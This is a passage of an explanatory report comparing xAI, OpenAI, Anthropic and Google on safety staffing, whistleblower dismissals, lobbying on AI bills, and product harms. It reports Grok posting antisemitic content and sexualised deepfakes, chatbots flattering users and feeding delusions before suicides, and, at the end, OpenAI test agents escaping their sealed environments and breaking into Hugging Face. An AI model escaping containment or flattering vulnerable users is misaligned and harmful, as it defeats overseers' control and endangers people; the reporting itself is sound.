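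xAI's new structure had four parts, none of them for safety: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents. Musk told the staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

Former employees gave The Verge a harsher account. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," one said in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* also reports a claim that Musk wanted Grok less restricted because he regarded safety measures as censorship. The harshest remarks come from one or two anonymous people. They probably knew the company well, but outsiders can't check what they saw, and a few unhappy former employees may not be typical.

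Musk did not deny that xAI lacked a safety department. According to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), he replied that safety was everyone's job at the company. He dismissed separate safety teams as fake departments meant to calm outsiders, and said that Tesla and SpaceX had none.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI that autumn, had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI instead releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his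 objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Some online commenters suggested that people who resign on principle should disclose how much money they made before they left. The request is reasonable, although a person who still holds shares loses money by damaging the company. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he wrote many of the rules himself and still concluded that they were not the main problem.

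Anthropic has had fewer public resignations of this kind. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers leaving both Anthropic and OpenAI with warnings in the same week of February 2026. Jacob Coxon's departure on September 7 was more damaging. He had worked on training models at both companies, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had understood, but were racing anyway because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

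Two senior colleagues largely agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously Anthropic's staff take the risk of extinction. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) recorded these replies but no official one from the company. Amodei called for pacing AI development five days after Coxon's post, though he gave other reasons for doing so.

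Hubinger and Marks wrote this while working at Anthropic, which is good evidence that its staff can speak openly but much weaker evidence that speaking openly changes anything. Coxon complained that people at Anthropic understood the danger and kept going, and his colleagues' replies mostly confirmed this.

### Dismissals in dispute

The most serious claim against xAI comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and soon moved into a leadership position. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He also alleges that Ba dismissed him in September 2025,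 just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

If the date is right, the dismissal came within weeks of xAI's first full safety framework and the release of Grok Code Fast 1. The timing is suggestive but does not prove the motive. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted when Kim filed the suit that no court had tested his claims. The companies did not immediately comment. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned share offering, when bad publicity would hurt it most. By then he had also become president of the Center for AI Safety.

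Kim says in the suit that Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him, but other former employees who spoke to The Verge blamed Musk. Both accounts could be partly true, since Musk may have wanted tests for weapons and still disliked limits on sexual or political content. Kim's account is more favorable to Musk, though Kim has no obvious reason to flatter him.

OpenAI's dispute is more recent and involves more people. Around October 1, 2026, the company dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it.

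OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not disclose what information was involved.

The researchers gave separate accounts, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected:

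- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni said that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter added that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

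They also denied telling The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to be strict about secrets, since a leak could help thieves or less careful competitors, and the law may limit what it can publish about former employees. But a single phrase about sensitive information explains little, because a dispute over email access is very different from a dispute over METR. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the type of information was crucial to judging whether such a damaging step was justified.

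OpenAI and Google have dismissed employees who had been inconvenient to them, for stated reasons that could also be true. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its AI ethics team, in 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers, but he believed that his complaints to the board about weak security had played a part. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a plan for erotic content in ChatGPT, for alleged sexual discrimination. She denied the allegation.

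The main conflict at Google DeepMind has been over military work. In 2024, nearly 200 employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. More recently, an AI engineer of Palestinian heritage told a British employment tribunal that Google had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies dismissing him for his opinions, according to the Future of Life Institute.

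Google won the only case on the institute's list that a tribunal has decided. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee in Britain, said that Google had made her redundant because she reported a manager's sexual misconduct. The judge dismissed all three of her claims. Her case did not concern AI safety, so it is little evidence of how Google DeepMind treats researchers who warn about a model.

The institute found no public reports of retaliation at Anthropic up to June 2026. This is a better record than the other companies have, though Anthropic is younger and smaller than Google.

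### What the whistleblowing policies promise

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo gave up his shares so that he could speak freely, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". A month later, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

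The Future of Life Institute has since scored the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each out of 10. The table shows the average scores and some of the criteria on which the policies differ.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 29 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Anonymous reports that investigators can reply to | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about top executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
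| Written acknowledgment within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting AI risks to outside safety bodies | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting that the company deceived evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks for retaliation in the year after an investigation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three averages are too close to rank. Anthropic has no separate channel for complaints about its top executives, even though Amodei has listed AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI. OpenAI scored zero for protecting staff who take concerns to outside safety bodies. The institute gave that score four months before Korbak said he had lost his job over his contact with such a body.

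xAI's score partly measures silence. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, and Google publishes some of its rules in a code of conduct. xAI has published no policy, so the institute relied on answers that the company gave in late 2025 and awarded zero where it had no information. xAI has stated that employees may take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Its staff have also taken other worries to the press. In July 2025, insiders leaked documents about a project that asked more than 200 employees to film their own faces to train Grok.

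Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and has required large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on each report. The law protects some xAI staff regardless of the company's own policy. It took effect too late to protect Kim, who will have to rely on older employment law.

### Does a company need a separate safety team?

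Musk is right that a safety department can exist for show. OpenAI's Superalignment team had famous leaders and an important purpose, but it reportedly received little of the computing power it was promised, and it lasted ten months. A company whose engineers all look for dangers as they build could easily be safer than one with a powerless safety department.

His examples are less convincing. For years SpaceX had a vice president in charge of build and flight reliability, a job much like the one he considers unnecessary. Government agencies also license rocket launches and can order car recalls, but nobody licenses new versions of Grok. In 2023 Reuters also documented at least 600 workplace injuries at SpaceX that had not been public, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its staff extensively.

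Rocket failures are also visible to everyone, whereas a model that could guide someone through making a virus looks like a harmless one until somebody tests it for that ability. Testing takes time that a product team would rather spend on something else.

Suppose an engineer finds, the evening before a launch, that a new model answers questions it should refuse. If safety is everyone's job, she tells her manager, whose success depends on launching in the morning. The manager may do the right thing, but has a strong incentive to decide that the problem can wait. An officer who can delay a launch and isn't responsible for delivering it would find it easier to say no. At xAI, Ba led both research and safety. If Kim's account is accurate, combining the two jobs failed in the way one would expect from this conflict of interest.

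Nuclear power plants, Robinson's model for the industry, use both approaches. Everyone who works at one has a duty to report problems, and the plant also employs safety staff who do not answer to the managers responsible for producing electricity. In the United States, government inspectors also work on site.

xAI does not follow Musk's principle strictly either. It has advertised for a *Manager, Safety Operations* in Texas, although the advertisement's warnings about violent threats and pornography suggest that the job mostly concerns harmful content. Somebody also ran the tests in the model card for Grok 4.6.

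The best evidence for Musk's view is that Grok got better at refusing dangerous requests after the departures of early 2026, so xAI evidently can build good filters without a prominent safety department. But building a filter rarely puts an engineer in conflict with the company's schedule, because the launch can still go ahead. A problem found in testing that no filter could fix by launch day would be harder to handle, and xAI has not identified anyone below Musk who could hold back the model in that case.

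## Calls for regulation and corporate lobbying

A law could give someone outside a company the power to hold back a dangerous model if nobody inside will do it. All four leaders have asked for government oversight of some kind, Musk as early as 2014. But the companies' lobbyists, their trade associations and the campaign groups that their executives fund have often asked legislators for something else.

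### Altman on licensing

Altman's requests to lawmakers have changed the most. In 2023 he urged the US Senate to introduce federal licensing and outside audits for AI. That year OpenAI also lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that a general model such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations until somebody adapted it for a particular use. In 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

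Altman's two testimonies are hard to reconcile, because a licence is a form of government approval. He may have decided that licensing would be too slow, or that Chinese competitors were too close behind. But OpenAI's models were far more capable in 2025 than in 2023, which should have strengthened his original case for licensing.

He has since partly returned to his earlier position. In the summer of 2026, he proposed a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards.

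### The bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier model safety, so most of the contests over regulation have been in the states. The table relies mainly on the Future of Life Institute's record, which runs to early June 2026.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Cautiously in favour after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Musk in favour |
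| SB 53, California (signed in 2025) | In favour | No public position | A trade group representing it opposed | No public position |
| RAISE Act, New York (enacted) | In favour, by Amodei's account | No recorded position | Trade groups with ties to it opposed | No public position |
| SB 315, Illinois (signed in July 2026) | In favour | In favour | A trade group it belongs to opposed | No public position |
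| Federal override of state AI laws | Opposed without a strong federal law | In favour in 2025 | Wanted federal leadership in 2025 | No public position |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the four state bills, and Musk's support for it is the best evidence that his conduct matches his warnings. He backed it publicly in 2024, when xAI was already building large models that the bill would probably have covered. OpenAI argued that the bill's requirements, including outside evaluations and incident reports, would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind argued similarly. Anthropic first raised concerns and helped reshape the bill, and Amodei then concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

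SB 53 requires much less of companies, mainly that they disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. OpenAI took no public position on the bill but wrote to Newsom that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, objected that the required disclosures could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

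The institute has no recorded position for Anthropic on New York's RAISE Act, but Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his company helped pass it. Groups with ties to Google said the act was too broad and could conflict with federal policy.

OpenAI's clearest change of direction is its support for SB 315, an Illinois law that requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In 2024, OpenAI had cited outside evaluation as a reason to oppose SB 1047. Anthropic backed the Illinois bill before OpenAI did. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Capitol News Illinois. That criticism is fair, though it could equally be a reason to write those standards.

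OpenAI's new position has limits. When Massachusetts considered its own safety bill, Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI objected to the AI provisions and suggested something closer to the Illinois law (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*).

Google's record is harder to interpret because a trade association speaks for many members, and its positions may not reflect what any one of them wants. Still, Google is large enough to object publicly when an association misrepresents it. In July, the institute recommended that Google DeepMind and OpenAI align their policy positions with their stated commitments to safety.

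### Overriding the states

Federal preemption means that Congress stops states from enforcing their own rules on a subject. A company can have good reasons to want this, since fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer. The important question is whether a federal law replaces the state rules.

The 2025 attempt in Congress to override state AI laws offered nothing to replace them. OpenAI supported override that year, calling for a single national framework, and Google warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Anthropic lobbied against the attempt, which put it at odds with the Trump administration, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. This could have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because most technology companies were trying to stay on good terms with the White House.

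In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would override state AI laws and set federal rules. LawAI, a research group on AI law, says Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner. Trahan said the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join. They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said Congress should leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

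### Political money

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties.

Leading the Future, a group on the other side, has raised over six times as much, with more than $125 million since mid-2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, helped to found it with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million on candidates. The Future of Life Institute describes Leading the Future's aim as fighting "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and rules on liability.

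Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company does not directly fund any super PACs, the American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Nothing in the public record contradicts him. But his statement covers only the company's money, not any personal donations by Brockman, one of its two most prominent leaders.

On November 30, 2026, Brockman and Altman published a memo proposing that AI companies prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. If Leading the Future still opposes mandatory safety testing, Brockman has helped build a campaign against writing into law what he now asks the industry to do. He could answer that he prefers voluntary limits, or he could remove any doubt by asking the group to change its position.

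The institute lists no comparable group for Google or xAI. Musk himself spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help elect Trump, but that spending did not focus on AI regulation.

### xAI in court

xAI has said almost nothing in its own name about bills on catastrophic risk. It has been much more active against other state AI laws. In December 2025 it sued over a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, and on April 9, 2026, it sued to block Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems.

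The Colorado law covers systems that help make decisions such as who gets a mortgage or a job. xAI argued that it was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI also said the law would force Grok to promote the state's views on racial justice. In its complaint, xAI warned of "enormous burdens on xAI and the AI industry" and appealed to "American AI dominance" (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

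Two weeks later the US Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). On April 28 a judge suspended enforcement at both sides' request while Colorado reconsidered its rules (HR Dive, 2026).

None of this directly contradicts Musk's warnings, since someone can fear that AI will escape human control and also think that Colorado wrote a bad law about mortgages. xAI's legal argument is more worrying than its opposition to this particular law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that xAI called developing a model an "expressive act" that the constitution protects. If courts accepted a broad version of that argument, companies could also use it against safety laws, including ones like the bill Musk supported in 2024.

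### The proposals of summer 2026

In June and July, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios compared the plans by the institution each man used as a model.

Amodei wanted AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Outside testers would examine models above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

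On July 14, Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body similar to FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Industry would fund the new body and the federal government would oversee it. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a frontier model. Altman and Musk both praised the plan, though Musk has not published a detailed one himself.

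The weak point in Hassabis's plan is that the review would be voluntary at first, so a company in a hurry could skip it. But the plan could begin within months, whereas Amodei's agency would need an act of Congress.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two weeks after Hassabis's proposal, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development, in case AI began to improve itself faster than people could understand or control. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures within a day.

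Amodei signed the letter, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Neither that article nor *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Altman, Hassabis, Musk or anyone from xAI among the signatories.

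Altman's absence from those lists matters least. He told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that he had discussed such tools with the White House. He wanted the government, not any single company, to decide when to use them. Google did not endorse the letter, though its head of AI safety signed it. xAI's silence is consistent with its record. Musk occasionally supports a proposal, but the company does nothing visible to advance it.

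Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the signatories who run companies, "They could just stop." Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project was more impressed, because people at bitterly competing companies had agreed on a warning.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic had the best lobbying record of the four companies until October 16, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft appalled several of the company's usual allies.

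Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

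The draft differed from what Amodei had asked for in June in ways that favoured Anthropic:

- Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they examined could pay them.
- He had wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model. The draft made Commerce prove its case to a judge who would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators.
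- The judge would have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic's bill would also have overridden parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which the company had supported. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending one. Hashim considered its provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

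Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put only some of the company's ideas into legal language. He said the damage threshold came from California law, that the government would keep its national security powers, and that Anthropic would rewrite the section on override to leave the states a larger role. He also defended a meaningful standard of proof, since the power to halt a model could be abused.

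Anthropic had reason to worry about government abuse, since in June the Commerce Department had used export-control rules to make it suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of release. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to take a model down before arguing about it. A law could allow this and still protect companies, for instance by making an emergency order expire after ten days unless a judge renewed it.

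The leak shows what Anthropic asked for when it did not expect the public to see. A company that publicly favours strong rules would normally open with strong ones, even in a discussion draft and even though companies often open a negotiation with less than they want.

### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks later, on November 30, Amodei published a much tougher outline, the second of his essays on pacing. According to Parekh, it would require companies to assess the risks of models they use only internally, and government agencies or government-licensed testers would examine frontier models. The government could block training runs as well as releases, and it could hold back a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. Amodei now wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas,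 and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

The outline corrects most of what critics disliked in the leaked draft. It is not yet legislative text, however, and the draft was.

Altman and Brockman's memo appeared within hours. It called for shared limits on how far AI should surpass people, but Parekh pointed out that it included no role for government and no means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global agreement to keep humans in control of AI.

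David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but that such requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

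Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who would bear the costs?

Sacks's charge depends on who would have to comply with each proposal.

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Where the main cost would fall |
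|---|---|---|
| SB 315's annual audits | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | On those developers |
| Amodei's June plan | Developers of models above a threshold of computing power | On those developers, for testing and security |
| Hassabis's standards body | Volunteers at first, later perhaps anyone selling a frontier model | On the industry, which would fund it |
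| Altman's international forum | Countries and companies that want access to frontier models and markets | On those that could not get certified |
| Amodei's November plan | Frontier developers, including for unreleased models | On those developers, mostly in lost time |

Sacks is right about fixed costs, which take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a hypothetical figure, it would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois law, and 0.01% at one earning $50 billion. But a start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay nothing, because the audit requirement would not apply to it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the revenue threshold and says that audits begin in 2028.

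His point about custom models is stronger if a law is badly written. A hospital might download a large open model and adjust it to summarise patient records. If the law treated the adjusted copy as a new frontier model, the hospital might need an audit it could not afford. If the law instead held the original developer responsible, the hospital would have no obligations under it. Exempting every adjusted copy would also be a mistake, since someone could use the same process to remove a model's safeguards.

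Amodei wants a legal waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. This would most affect the leading company, since the others could use the time to catch up. In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve Anthropic's lead for longer. The effect on competition therefore depends on whether the law would slow all companies' models or only those that advance the frontier.

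Amodei's demands about China fit the charge better. In July he called for tighter controls on advanced chips and on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Those measures might well improve safety, but they would mainly burden developers of cheap open models that compete with Claude and have little effect on Anthropic.

A company can also benefit from a weak law that blocks stronger ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. A company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little by supporting a law that requires one. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's for SB 315 are therefore useful but required fairly little sacrifice. Musk's support for SB 1047 was more significant than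 either, though he expressed it in a single post.

The leaked draft would have given Anthropic this second kind of benefit, because it overrode state safety laws and left the Commerce Department no power to set stricter standards later. The November outline would do the opposite and let the government halt Anthropic's own training. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and the text Anthropic's lobbyists bring to them will be better evidence of what the company wants than either essay.

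## Harms, incidents and military use

Most of the rules the four leaders have proposed aim to prevent disasters that have not happened yet. But products the companies were selling, and models they were only testing, have already caused harm. How a company handled those cases is some evidence of how it would handle a worse one, if the comparison accounts for what the company knew beforehand, what it had promised and how quickly it acted.

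### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, the day before Musk unveiled Grok 4, the chatbot's X account posted attacks on Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". According to *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025), xAI deleted most of the worst posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok could post it. At the launch the next evening, Musk called the speed of AI progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

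xAI apologised a few days later. It explained that a change to the bot's instructions, live for about 16 hours, had told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Extremist posts therefore drew extremist replies.

xAI had already had a warning in May, when an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company promised then that nobody would be able to change the instructions without a review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two months later, xAI either missed the problem in review or did not carry out a review, and its monitoring took most of a day to stop it.

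The legal consequences were slight. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts. Six days after the incident, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million and similar contracts with xAI's competitors.

### Sexualised images of women and children

The second Grok scandal did far more damage. X users found that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) traces the practice to June or July 2025, and it became a craze at the end of December.

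Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok generated differ. Common Sense Media cites Bloomberg's figure of nearly 6,700 an hour in early January, a rate that would produce about 1.8 million in eleven days. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* gives a total of over a million. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that at least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material.

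The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of Grok's images to estimate that it made 23,000 sexualised images of children in under two weeks. "At least" is too strong, because the true number could be lower and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. But even a tenth of the estimate would be 2,300 images.

xAI's usage policy already prohibited sexualising children and making pornographic images of real people. This was a rule for users, however, and Grok did not reliably enforce it. X's first response also put the responsibility on users. Its safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

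On January 9, xAI limited the image feature to paying subscribers, which Common Sense Media called profiting from the abuse. Payment records make offenders easier to trace but don't help the people depicted. On January 15, xAI restricted the editing of images of real people, but Common Sense Media's testers could still produce revealing deepfakes fairly easily that day with a free account. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the service.

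xAI therefore took about two weeks to restrict the feature after the craze began, and more than six months after the first users tried it. The problem did not require new research. xAI could have switched the editing feature off on the first day and worked on a better filter afterwards.

Several governments, including California's, opened investigations, and a few temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began its inquiry in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October (Ofcom, 2026). By then it was also worried about how X dealt with illegal hate and terrorist content (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The European Commission is investigating too, and Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. An EU ban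 on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, eleven months after the craze.

### Lawsuits over suicides

Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

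In October 2025 the Raines added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its safeguards. ChatGPT's guidelines once required it to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the family, OpenAI instructed the model in May 2024 to stay in the conversation instead, and in February 2025 removed suicide from the list of forbidden subjects and instructed the model only to take care. The family say that Adam's use of ChatGPT then rose from a few dozen chats a day to about 300.

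It is easier to establish that the guidelines changed than why. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, so a company could reasonably want the model to continue the conversation and steer the person towards help. But that policy is safe only if the model's safeguards keep working over hours or weeks of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged on the day the lawsuit was filed that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

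OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in court that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, about five months after his death.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Many would have been in danger without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure harm that it caused, but at this scale even small changes to the guidelines can affect many people at risk.

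States have since sued OpenAI, as the families did, and by November 2026 at least eight had suits under way over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Part of Florida's case concerns the tendency of GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to flatter people and agree with them. PPC Land says this tendency was designed into the model. OpenAI says an April 2025 update went too far in that direction, and it withdrew the update within days. It also says it has built protections for children into the product and will keep improving it.

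Google's first cases involved Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters and whose founders had left Google to start it. In 2024 Google hired them back and paid a reported $2.7 billion, partly to license Character.AI's technology. That October, Megan Garcia sued both companies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of the characters. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate business. A judge let the case proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle it and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. By then, Character.AI had stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats.

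A lawsuit about Gemini implicates Google more directly. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, alleged that Gemini had fed his son's delusions and encouraged him to kill himself. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is similar. Even if both companies are right about the referrals, their chatbots could still have made things worse.

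Grok seems to have the same weakness. Common Sense Media found that Grok responded properly only to the most explicit statements about self-harm and sometimes discouraged users from seeking professional help.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious incident, which involved no customers, occurred in July 2026 while it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

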